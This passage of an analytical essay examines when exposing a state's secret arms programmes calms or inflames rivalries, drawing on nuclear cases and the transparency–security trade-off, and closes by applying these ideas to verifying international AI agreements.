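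The Mediterranean delay prompted Williams to ask whether it was meant to protect American ships, and the EU declined to comment. Like the missing physics papers, the delay suggests that there is something to hide but reveals little else, because the affected areas are far too large to show an enemy where any ship is.

### What hiding costs

Hiding also makes a programme slower and more expensive. Tunnels cost more than sheds and take longer to build. Engineers who can work only at night or between satellite passes lose much of each day, and scientists who cannot talk freely to colleagues are slower to find their mistakes.

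Moving a programme into a better-protected site can greatly reduce its output. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with about 50,000 at Natanz. With the same machines, Fordow would take roughly 17 times as long to enrich the same amount of uranium. If exposing Natanz did push Iran towards Fordow, Iran was pushed towards a plant that was harder to bomb but much less productive.

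New hiding places can also produce new signs. If the state in the earlier example removes two of its four signs, outsiders have a 64 per cent chance of catching it. If it also digs a tunnel whose spoil heap has a 40 per cent chance of being noticed, their chance rises to 78 per cent. In January 2026 satellite images showed new roofs over two bombed buildings at Isfahan and Natanz. Analysts could no longer see inside, but they could tell that Iran was working there. Tunnels can also make an arsenal look larger than it is, as China's tunnels did to the Georgetown group.

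Another drawback of limiting satellite images is that it encourages other countries to obtain their own. In August 2026 Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which operate imaging satellites. Kelevitch reads the pact partly as a response to the discovery that "borrowed imagery can be switched off". The Saudis surely had other reasons to sign, but each additional country with satellites makes the next American request to withhold images less effective.

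How difficult concealment is depends on what a state is trying to hide. India only had to hide brief work at shafts it had already dug, which it did by working at night and tidying the site. An enrichment plant is harder to hide because it takes years to build and needs thousands of machines, a large workforce and a steady supply of uranium. Iran tried to build two in secret, and outsiders found both before either was fully running.

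## The case that it matters who is told, what and when

People who hold the conditional view think that exposure has no single effect on a rivalry, because the effect depends on who is told, how much detail they get and when. Officials who learn a secret privately can wait, bargain or pretend not to know. Once the secret is public, they have to answer to voters, allies and rivals who know that they know. Khrushchev, for example, learned nothing about his own missiles from Gilpatric's speech, but afterwards it was harder for him to bluff with them.

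### When publicity weakens a rule

Governments often publicise a violation to shame the violator and warn others. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that this can backfire. A state that learns many others are breaking a rule expects less disgrace for breaking it too, which they call the pessimism mechanism. It may also arm in self-defence if it learns that a neighbour is arming, which they call the threat mechanism.

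The model has three states. A may secretly break a ban on nuclear weapons. E, the enforcer, can see whether A has done so, but B sees only what E reveals. If E reveals a programme and forces A to give it up, B has no reason to arm. If E reveals a programme that it can't stop, B may arm too. E therefore does best to hide a programme if B would react to it and E can't stop A, and to reveal it otherwise.

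B may see through this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arming leaves B 2 points worse off if A is unarmed and 3 points better off if A is armed. B should then arm if it thinks the chance that A is armed is above 40 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that A starts a programme, and E can stop half of such programmes, E will stay silent in 85 cases out of 100. A will be secretly armed in 15 of those 85, or about 18 per cent, so B stays unarmed. But if there is a 70 per cent chance that A starts a programme, the chance that A is armed when E is silent rises to 54 per cent. B would then arm, even though A might have no weapons. Carnegie and Carson accept that an enforcer known to hide violations can erode trust in the ban.

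A test of the model covered 13 secret nuclear programmes that the United States knew about after the late 1960s. American officials hid what they knew about the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case they thought that they couldn't stop the programme and that other countries would react to it. In the other eight cases, at least one of these conditions was missing, and the United States shared its information.

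By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries further away would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret. The United States treated South Korea differently in 1975 because it had more influence there than in Israel. It consulted the countries that might supply nuclear equipment, leaked its concerns to the press and threatened to cut loans and military aid. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

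These cases show what American officials believed about publicity, but not whether they were right. Egypt's president publicly warned of a possible Israeli bomb in 1960, and *The New York Times* reported in 1970 that the United States assumed Israel had one. Israel's neighbours therefore knew more than B does in the model, although nobody had officially confirmed the bomb. Carnegie and Carson also count private talks with other governments as publicity, so their results apply less to an analyst who publishes to the whole world.

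Another of Carnegie and Carson's examples is more directly about leaks. In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed to cancel an order for plants that could extract bomb material from used reactor fuel, in return for American arms and security guarantees. The deal leaked to the American press, and Brazil, which had been willing to make the concession only in secret, then backed out.

### Protecting the source of a secret

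A government with evidence against a rival may also stay silent because publishing would reveal how it got the evidence. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines this problem in nuclear cases. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy won wide support by publishing photographs of the Soviet missiles, but in March 1963 a CIA memorandum complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Carnegie and Carson quote the memorandum in *Secrets in Global Governance*, a draft chapter of their later book, as an example of the harm disclosure can do.

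The obvious remedy is to publish the conclusion and withhold the evidence, but then outsiders have to trust a government with an interest in the outcome. Another is to show the evidence only to close allies, but that may reach too few governments. To win a vote on the IAEA's board, for instance, the United States might need the support of Ghana and Estonia but be willing to show raw intelligence only to Britain and Australia.

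Carnegie and Carson prefer a third remedy, in which the government gives its evidence to an international inspectorate that keeps it secret, checks it and publishes only its findings. The inspectorate needs secure storage, a short list of staff with access and a reputation for impartiality. Its security doesn't have to be perfect. An official at one international organisation told them that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but the systems still kept the information from everyone else.

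Their study found that better protection of secrets at the IAEA led governments to share more intelligence with it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. But the agency also gained stronger inspection powers after the 1991 Gulf War, which may explain part of the fall. Governments still choose what to share, so they can direct inspectors towards enemies and away from friends. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that sharing intelligence creates risks for both spies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

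Commercial satellites make the dilemma easier to escape, because a government can show their pictures to allies and the public without revealing what its own satellites can do. But Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) points out that the government then has little formal control over what else the companies sell or publish.

### Showing a weapon and hiding how it works

States face a similar choice about their own secret weapons. A new tank still works if the enemy has heard of it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy finds the flaw. However, a secret method can't deter a rival who doesn't know it exists. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that the choice should depend on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could respond.

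They give one example of a capability worth hiding and one of a capability worth revealing. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. It would have been valuable in war, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so the United States had strong reason to hide it. In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and changing the Soviet air defence system's codes and procedures would have been expensive.

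In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long developed the argument into a theory of peacetime competition and tested it on Cold War submarine hunting. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by building quieter ones. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who then built quieter submarines. The United States took years to regain part of its advantage. The loss was a serious setback for American war plans, but it may have helped crisis stability by making the Soviet submarines more likely to survive a first strike.

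A state can sometimes benefit from both secrecy and disclosure by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false technical information. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach more generally, and adds that a weapon may fail when needed if secrecy has prevented realistic practice with it. Disclosure might also lead countries other than the rival to copy the technology, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Correspondence*.

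Green and Long write about a state's own weapons, but their test also works for the signs that give away a rival's programme. An analyst who publishes a sign that is easy to remove, such as equipment left out overnight, may never see it again, as the Americans learned in India. Outsiders lose much less when the published sign is hard to remove, such as a large building or a steady demand for uranium. The loss also depends on whether outsiders have another way to find the programme.

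### How published images change public opinion

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos call control over such choices the "disclosure decision" and argue that commercial satellites have taken much of it away from governments. After meeting Kim Jong-un in 2018, President Trump announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. *Private Eyes in the Sky* recounts that within months researchers used commercial images to identify 13 hidden North Korean missile bases. The summit agreement may not have banned the bases, but their discovery made Trump's claim harder to believe.

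The two researchers surveyed 2,067 Americans in January 2020 to find out how such images affect the public. *Information Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides by Lin-Greenberg, describes the design. In one experiment, participants read that the president had announced that a rival was speeding up its nuclear programme and preparing to test a missile that could hit the United States. They then read that either the CIA, the satellite company Planet Labs or the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had released images of the rival's sites, which confirmed or contradicted the president. A second experiment tested images of activity that the government had not acknowledged.

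The commercial images strengthened the effect of government information when the two agreed and weakened it when they didn't. Participants' ratings of the sources may help explain why. They considered US intelligence agencies the most capable, at 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.31 for the think tank and 3.29 for the company. But they also considered the agencies the most politicised, at 3.16 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.85 for the think tank and 2.89 for the company. A private source that people consider less capable can partly make up for it by seeming more independent.

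The sample had too many veterans and too few Hispanic and higher-income people to represent the country exactly. Participants also reacted to an imaginary crisis in which no opponents or commentators disputed the pictures. The experiments measured public opinion, which is only one influence on what leaders do. They give no direct evidence about how a rival government would respond.

The researchers nevertheless think publicity can push leaders towards or away from confrontation, depending on what it shows. In Good Authority, they borrow Carson's idea of a "backstage", where rivals can send each other messages through secret military moves without stirring up their own publics. If a private company's photographs expose such a move, a leader who would have ignored it may feel forced to respond.

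### Silence over Syria and publicity over Ukraine

Israel relied on this kind of secrecy in 2007. That spring it showed American officials photographs of a nearly complete nuclear reactor inside a building in eastern Syria. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), George W. Bush recalls that he offered to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it under international supervision. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, didn't want to wait for diplomacy. Israel bombed the building on 6 September and said nothing publicly.

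Israeli officials stayed silent about the attack on Syria because they thought President Bashar al-Assad would be under less pressure to retaliate if nobody boasted of it. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, and Assad later told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building. Syria then cleared the site. When American officials published their evidence in April 2008, Bush said that earlier disclosure could have increased the risk of retaliation. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018.

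The silence may not be why Syria never retaliated. Assad had a much weaker military than Israel, and he could hardly complain about losing a reactor that he had illegally hidden from inspectors. Syria still did nothing after the Institute for Science and International Security identified the probable site from commercial images in October 2007, seven weeks after the attack, though tempers may have cooled by then. In 1981 Israel announced its attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor within about a day, and Iraq, which was busy fighting Iran, didn't strike back either. Silence probably made it easier for Assad to hold back, but these cases don't show that it was necessary.

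It also hindered the IAEA, which neither Israel nor the United States told about the reactor before the bombing. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, protested that it had lost the chance to establish the facts. Inspectors reached the site in June 2008, after Syria had put up a new building there, and the agency took until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

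As Russia massed troops around Ukraine, the United States warned Moscow privately before it went public. In early November 2021 the CIA director, William Burns, flew to Moscow to tell the Russian government that Washington knew what it was planning. In December US officials disclosed an intelligence assessment that Russia could attack with up to 175,000 troops, and in the following weeks they accused Russia of preparing to fake a Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war. Neither the private warning nor the public ones stopped Russia from invading on 24 February 2022.

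The releases may also have prepared allies for the invasion, and Western governments agreed on severe sanctions within days. They may have made any attack that Russia staged and blamed on Ukraine less convincing, since people had already heard about the plan. But the invasion itself was shocking enough to unite those governments, so it is hard to say how much the warnings added.

The episode also shows that withholding evidence can make a disclosure less believable. When reporters asked for proof that Russia was planning a fake video, the State Department's spokesman declined to provide any, and one reporter compared the answer to past American claims about Iraqi weapons. Sharing intelligence privately had not convinced every ally either. France's top general later said that French intelligence had doubted that Russia would invade, because conquering Ukraine would require such great sacrifices.

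Once the war began, pictures of Russian forces became useful for fighting them. Within days a Ukrainian minister publicly asked satellite companies for sharp images in real time to help his country's army, according to CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022).

After destroying Syria's reactor, Israel stayed silent to make it easier for Syria not to retaliate. The United States spoke out about Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine so that Russia would find it harder to deceive other countries. The situations were different, so the comparison is loose. Still, publicity is more useful when a rival's plan depends on lying to third parties, and silence is more useful when the rival would like to back down without losing face.

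### What an analyst can hold back

An independent analyst has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each reduces a different harm, but most make the findings harder to check.

| Choice | Harm it reduces | Cost in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Publish totals without locations | Attacks on particular sites | Readers can't repeat the count |
| Delay publication | Attacks on aircraft, trucks and troops | Nobody can check a claim until the images appear |
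| Blur or crop images | Identification of equipment | Critics may suspect that the missing detail contradicts the claim |
| Privately warn a government | Public pressure to retaliate or arm | The public learns nothing, and the government may bury the finding |
| Privately warn an inspectorate | Public pressure, and removal of evidence before a visit | The public has to trust the inspectors |
| Publish everything | False alarms and official lies | None, since anyone can check |

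Totals are often enough for a debate about arms races. Readers can't check a bare total, but they can judge an analyst's record. Kristensen and Norris, for example, closely estimated the American stockpile, which is a good reason to take their estimates for other countries seriously.

Delaying the release of an image protects aircraft and troops, which will usually have moved by the time it is published, but not a half-built reactor. Lawfare distinguishes between a delayed image that documents harm to civilians and a near-real-time product that identifies one side's military assets during a war. The distinction may matter to analysts personally, as Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* examines whether some commercial satellite support comes close enough to the fighting to change its providers' legal position. Delay also makes images less useful as warnings, because a picture of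 troops gathering is of little use after they have invaded.

Blurring a satellite image can hide a weapon while leaving the construction around it visible. A missile truck 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 240 pixels at half-metre resolution. At 10-metre resolution, it covers less than one pixel, while a building 100 metres long still spans ten. But blurring protects little if anyone can buy the original from the satellite company, using the published date and place to find it. Cropping has a similar weakness, because other researchers can often work out the location from roads and hills.

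Warning a government privately avoids a public row, but it doesn't remove the danger of a preventive attack. Israel and the United States kept the Syrian reactor secret for months before Israel bombed it. Officials who receive the warning may also have reasons to suppress it, as American officials did with five nuclear programmes.

It is usually safer to tell an inspectorate, which cannot bomb the site and can ask for access before the state has time to remove evidence. But an inspectorate can act only where a state has accepted inspections. No international body has the right to inspect China's missile silos, for example, so the researchers who found them had no inspectorate to tell.

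Analysts could also set a deadline for action before they publish, as people who find software flaws often do. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A state given such a warning may use the time to hide its programme, so an analyst would need to warn inspectors instead, and publish later if they did nothing.

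Full publication is most justified when someone is spreading a false alarm. A private correction would have left the public believing that China had 3,000 warheads and that a Tehran basement held a nuclear facility.

Existing ethics guidance helps with parts of this. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020, sets standards for online investigations of war crimes and human rights abuses. It recommends that investigators assess the risks to people before they start, collect no more than they need, record their methods so others can check them, and be honest about the limits of their knowledge. The Locus Charter (2021), a set of principles for people who work with location data, asks them to understand the likely effects of their work, do no harm and use as little data as the purpose requires.

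This advice supports removing names, faces and exact positions that a story doesn't need. It is less helpful when the location itself is the evidence, or when the possible harm is an arms race years later rather than an injury to someone in the picture. The advice to record methods can also conflict with the advice to do no harm, because a state can use an explanation of how an analyst found one site to hide the next.

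Analysts can ask for a second opinion, but probably nobody they ask will know everything relevant. Colleagues can check whether a building is an enrichment plant, but probably won't know about secret negotiations that publication might upset. Officials may know about the negotiations but have their own reasons for wanting nothing published. The analyst in the Stanley Center's account of the Iranian site had to guess why the officials wanted a delay.

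## Whether arming can be revealed without revealing weakness

Information that shows whether a state is arming may also help an enemy attack it. For example, a photograph that proves a missile base is not growing may also show an enemy where to aim. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off. The calming and targeting views disagree mainly about how often evidence can reveal whether a state is arming without exposing it to attack.

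Coe and Vaynman seek to explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit their arms, even though both would save money. They think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. In their account, states refuse because the inspectors would see other things too.

### Two states and a secret choice

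In the model, state A watches state B, which may arm. In each period, A either makes B an offer on the disputed issue or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If B accepts the offer, it secretly decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it, and A has to make better offers from then on. If it fails, B can try again, but A may have detected the attempt.

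Under a deal, state A gives state B a better settlement as long as A sees no sign that B is arming. B can choose whether to admit inspectors. Inspections make an attempt to arm more likely to be caught, but what the inspectors learn may help A if the two states later fight.

If B keeps inspectors out, A has only its spies, intercepted messages and satellites. A deal can then work only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

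| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now |
| λ | The chance that one attempt to arm succeeds |
| τ | The chance that A detects an attempt |
| S | The surplus, meaning what the two states together gain by having a deal |
| k | What an attempt costs B (not the *k* of the earlier missile example) |
| W | What B can expect once it has armed |
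| V | What B can expect if the deal collapses before it has armed |

The left side is what B risks by cheating. B loses the benefits of the deal if its attempt succeeds, because success is public, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain from the attempt, minus its cost.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 1 in each period and δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. Conflict would leave A with 7 and B with 2 and destroy the remaining 1, so S is 1. Once armed, B could expect 5, so W−V is 3. An attempt costs 0.1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success.

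The right side then comes to 0.44. If A has a 10 per cent chance of detecting an attempt, the left side is 0.25, so B cheats and no deal is possible. If A's chance is 50 per cent, the left side is 0.54 and B shows restraint. The threshold is about 36 per cent. The calming view is strongest here, because better intelligence makes a deal possible even though B is no friendlier than before.

### When the same images help an attacker

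Now suppose the images that raise A's chance of detection to 50 per cent also show A how to fight B more effectively. A's value from conflict rises from 7 to 8, and B's falls from 2 to 1. Conflict still destroys 1, so S stays the same, but W−V grows from 3 to 4. The right side rises to 0.62, above 0.54, so restraint fails again. A would now need a 61 per cent chance of detection for restraint to hold.

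This happens because A won't accept a deal worth less to it than fighting. Before the exposure, A could leave B with as much as 3, but afterwards it will leave B no more than 2. B still loses 1 if it is caught, but it now gains 3 instead of 2 if it arms successfully.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B chooses whether to open up, so applying it to forced exposure is an extension. A state that has admitted inspectors can expel them and arm openly. With these numbers, B would do that unless the deal gave it at least about 2.5, which leaves at most 7.5 for A. If inspections raised A's value from fighting above 7.5, no deal could satisfy both states, however well inspectors detected cheating.

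A state can't expel a satellite. If its images gave A a 70 per cent chance of detection, restraint would be possible even after the shift in military advantage. But B would get at most 2 from the deal, which is what it could have got by fighting before anyone exposed it. A would receive everything the two states saved by avoiding conflict.

The example also assumes that A keeps watching, because τ is the chance of catching each new attempt. Photographing the same sites every month can raise τ, but a leak of a bunker's blueprints may help an attacker for years without helping to reveal the next attempt to arm.

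Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring gave the inspecting state no military advantage, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With instant detection, a state that cheated would be no better off militarily than without the deal, and it would lose the deal's benefits. So in their theory, the trade-off between revealing arming and revealing weakness matters more than the temptation to cheat.

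The danger that inspections will reveal a state's weaknesses depends partly on what the deal limits. A ban on making bomb material requires inspecting a few large plants that work slowly, while a ban on turning the material into bombs might require inspecting many military bases, where the work could pass for ordinary explosives testing. The danger also depends on what else is near the inspected sites. Inspectors at a civilian company's plant in a country with a free press will learn few military secrets, but inspectors at a secretive army's base may learn many. A state with a survivable force can safely reveal more, since an enemy that knows more about it still can't disarm it.

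### Iraq's palaces

Coe and Vaynman first test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors were trying to confirm that it had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003.

American intelligence was not good enough to support a deal without inspections. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. But the United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

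The worst disputes were over Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons work and guarding Saddam. An inspector checking either for weapons could learn how to get past the guards. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places, and captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing the danger to the regime. High-level American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

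A state with nothing illegal to hide may still refuse inspections, because secrecy protects its position in a war. In an online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that in their model, state B keeps inspectors out even when its rival, A, already knows that B will try to arm.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which goes further than their evidence. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq held back for a different reason, which was that both continued denial and further admissions made sanctions unlikely to end. Iraq's leaders also had persistent trouble controlling the subordinates who had to carry out their policy. Baliga and Sjöström describe Saddam's refusal to remove all doubt about his weapons, which suggests another motive, although Coe and Vaynman reject the common view that he was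 trying to deter Iran.

*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration invaded mainly to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

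Coe and Vaynman also argue that inspectors could have proved that Iraq had no weapons, because the American-led Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost after the invasion. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Inspectors dealing with Saddam's government would have had a much harder job.

### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

After the First World War the great powers limited large warships but failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties had no inspections and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily see that work was under way. Small breaches of the tonnage limits were harder to detect, but the British Admiralty thought larger ones would soon be discovered.

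Aircraft were different, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Armies could expand just as fast by calling up conscripts. Inspections could have helped, and the British and French thought intrusive supervision had worked in Germany after 1919. But Britain didn't want inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know.

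Britain feared that inspections would expose its weakness to its allies as well as its enemies. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help France against a German attack, and ministers worried that France would see how little the promise was worth. This danger is wider than the one in the model, where the harm comes from the watching state using what it learns to fight. Unilateral exposure can also damage a state's standing with its allies, because they can read the published reports.

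Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive arms suggests another explanation, that states limited the weapons they thought most threatening. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the records. Each government tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive, and the negotiators never agreed on which weapons were offensive and which were defensive.

The naval treaties held back spending on large warships for over a decade, but broke down in the 1930s after political changes in Germany and Japan. Limits were possible because rivals could count each other's battleships, but they also depended on both governments being willing to keep them.

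### Counting launchers in the Cold War

Most Cold War agreements limited weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Both governments had understood early on that inspections could expose their own secrets. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA said that more frequent and less restricted inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but would also expose more American secrets.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. They discussed inspections because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. But in 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets to protect.

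Coe and Vaynman mainly compare two attempts to limit long-range weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately doubted that their own side could accept such inspections. The SALT I talks succeeded in 1972 without inspections. Satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

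Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to the arrival of American spy satellites. The timing doesn't fit well, since Corona had been returning film since 1960. Satellites improved during the decade, but the balance of forces also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, which Coe and Vaynman acknowledge was another reason the Soviets disliked it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more ICBM launchers than the United States. Better satellites probably made a deal easier to check, but the Soviets also had much less to lose by signing one.

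Even watching from space depended partly on consent. The superpowers watched each other without asking permission, but they also agreed not to interfere with the satellites that checked treaties. Formal bans on such interference began with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, according to Gleason (2020). Iran in 2026 had no such agreement with the companies photographing it.

### A sensor at the factory gate

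The best evidence that a state can reveal its arming without revealing much else comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. These missiles were small and moved on trucks, so satellites couldn't reliably count them. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, but American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, perhaps even at civilian sites such as cereal factories.

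The solution was to inspect less and measure only what distinguished a banned missile from a permitted one. The Soviet Union made the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, in the same factory as the SS-25, which it allowed. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory exit that could tell the missiles apart without anyone opening their canisters. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

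Both sides had agreed in advance on what the sensor would record. A later article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021), lists such "demonstrable control over information" among three things to consider in judging whether a new technology will help arms control, along with how much it improves a state's own intelligence and how it affects concealment. Unilateral exposure usually gives the watched state no such control. A satellite that photographs a missile factory also photographs its guards, power supply and neighbours, and only the publisher decides what to leave out.

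Besides the sensor, another reason for the treaty was that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about secrecy. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would show how weak and disorganised they were. Foreigners would "see all that shame", he said. The political leaders overruled him, because they thought the truth would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power.

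Britain had refused inspections in 1932 to hide a similar weakness, but leaders' fear that someone would exploit it had since changed. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, make the related point that the trade-off depends on what each government thinks it needs to keep secret, which can change. The same photograph may therefore be harmless between two states that don't expect to fight and dangerous between two that do.

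### Objections to the model

The theory is hard to test because Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials said about it. If leaders who want a deal play down the risk of inspections, and leaders who don't want one exaggerate it, the trade-off will seem to explain outcomes that had other causes. The three sets of cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

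Several of the model's assumptions also fit unilateral exposure poorly. One is that both states know how much damage inspections would do to B. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that in Iraq the United States largely failed to see how dangerous inspections were for Saddam. Part of that conflict therefore came from a misunderstanding that the model rules out.

In the model, A may miss an attempt by B to arm, but it never detects one that didn't happen. Independent analysts have raised such false alarms, as with the supposed 3,000 Chinese warheads. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their main results. A higher rate would make deals harder, because A might punish B even when B had kept to the deal, which would give B less reason to keep to it.

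The model also assumes that A's monitoring can never help B, because B would already have announced anything that made it look strong. But in Fearon's account, Japan in 1904 could not convince Russia of its strength without endangering its war plan. An outside report on the quality of Japan's army might have made Russia more cautious without revealing how Japan meant to attack.

In the model, B reveals that it has armed as soon as it succeeds, because it wants to use its new strength in bargaining. Israel instead kept its nuclear weapons officially secret. If B can arm secretly, A needs a better chance of detection than the formula implies.

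Domestic politics is a competing explanation for the shortage of deals. Coe and Vaynman answer that if inspections carried no risk, governments could accept as many as their most suspicious critics wanted. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, is less confident that critics would be satisfied. How much doubt to accept is a political choice, and opponents of a treaty can always describe some way of cheating that inspectors might miss.

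### Checking an agreement on AI

Rakotoarimanga (2026) points out in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that since New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia have had no binding agreement that gives each a view of the other's strategic nuclear forces. Researchers have begun to apply the trade-off to possible AI agreements, under which inspectors could also learn more than they came to check. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in data centres could gather detailed information about the hardware and its vulnerabilities.

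*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the trade-off would be severe for AI in general but mild for a ban on building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, and both will be in use everywhere. A superintelligence project would stand out, the paper argues, because it would need the largest data centres, and nothing else would depend on it until it succeeded. States could also keep their military AI on separate computers, so inspectors would see little of it.

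Daley's account suggests that it may be difficult to reveal arming without revealing weakness. The same cluster of chips may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Records meant to show only that a company stayed below an agreed limit might also reveal how often it ran experiments or how quickly its country could bring more compute into use. As tools for analysing such records improve, a government has more reason to withhold the records, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring technology could make agreement harder.

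A pause in AI development may also become harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. In an illustrative calculation, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. Cooperation lasts about 19 months in the model, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

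Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the risk that it helps a rival. Including that risk would probably shorten both periods. Faster secret progress also makes a deal harder in Coe and Vaynman's model, where it corresponds to a higher λ. In the first version of the worked example, where exposure gives A no military advantage, A needs a 36 per cent chance of detection if an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, and a 70 per cent chance of detection if that rises to 30 per cent.

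## How much of an AI programme can be seen from outside

The detection rates in those examples depend on how much of an AI programme outsiders can see, and on whether rivals fear the part that is visible. In the missile gap, Americans feared Soviet launchers, which satellites could count. Outsiders can also count an AI programme's buildings, but a rival may be more afraid of what the software running inside them can do.

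### What shows and what doesn't

| Part of the programme | How outsiders learn about it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power supply | Satellite images, permits, company announcements | Small sites in ordinary buildings |
| Chip purchases | Sales estimates, company filings | Compute rented abroad |
| Chip numbers and total compute at a site | Calculation from power and chip sales | The type of chip, and how many racks are empty |
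| Who uses a site, and for what | Company statements, leaks | Secret contracts, military work |
| Algorithms and unreleased models | Leaks, spies | Whether they exist at all |

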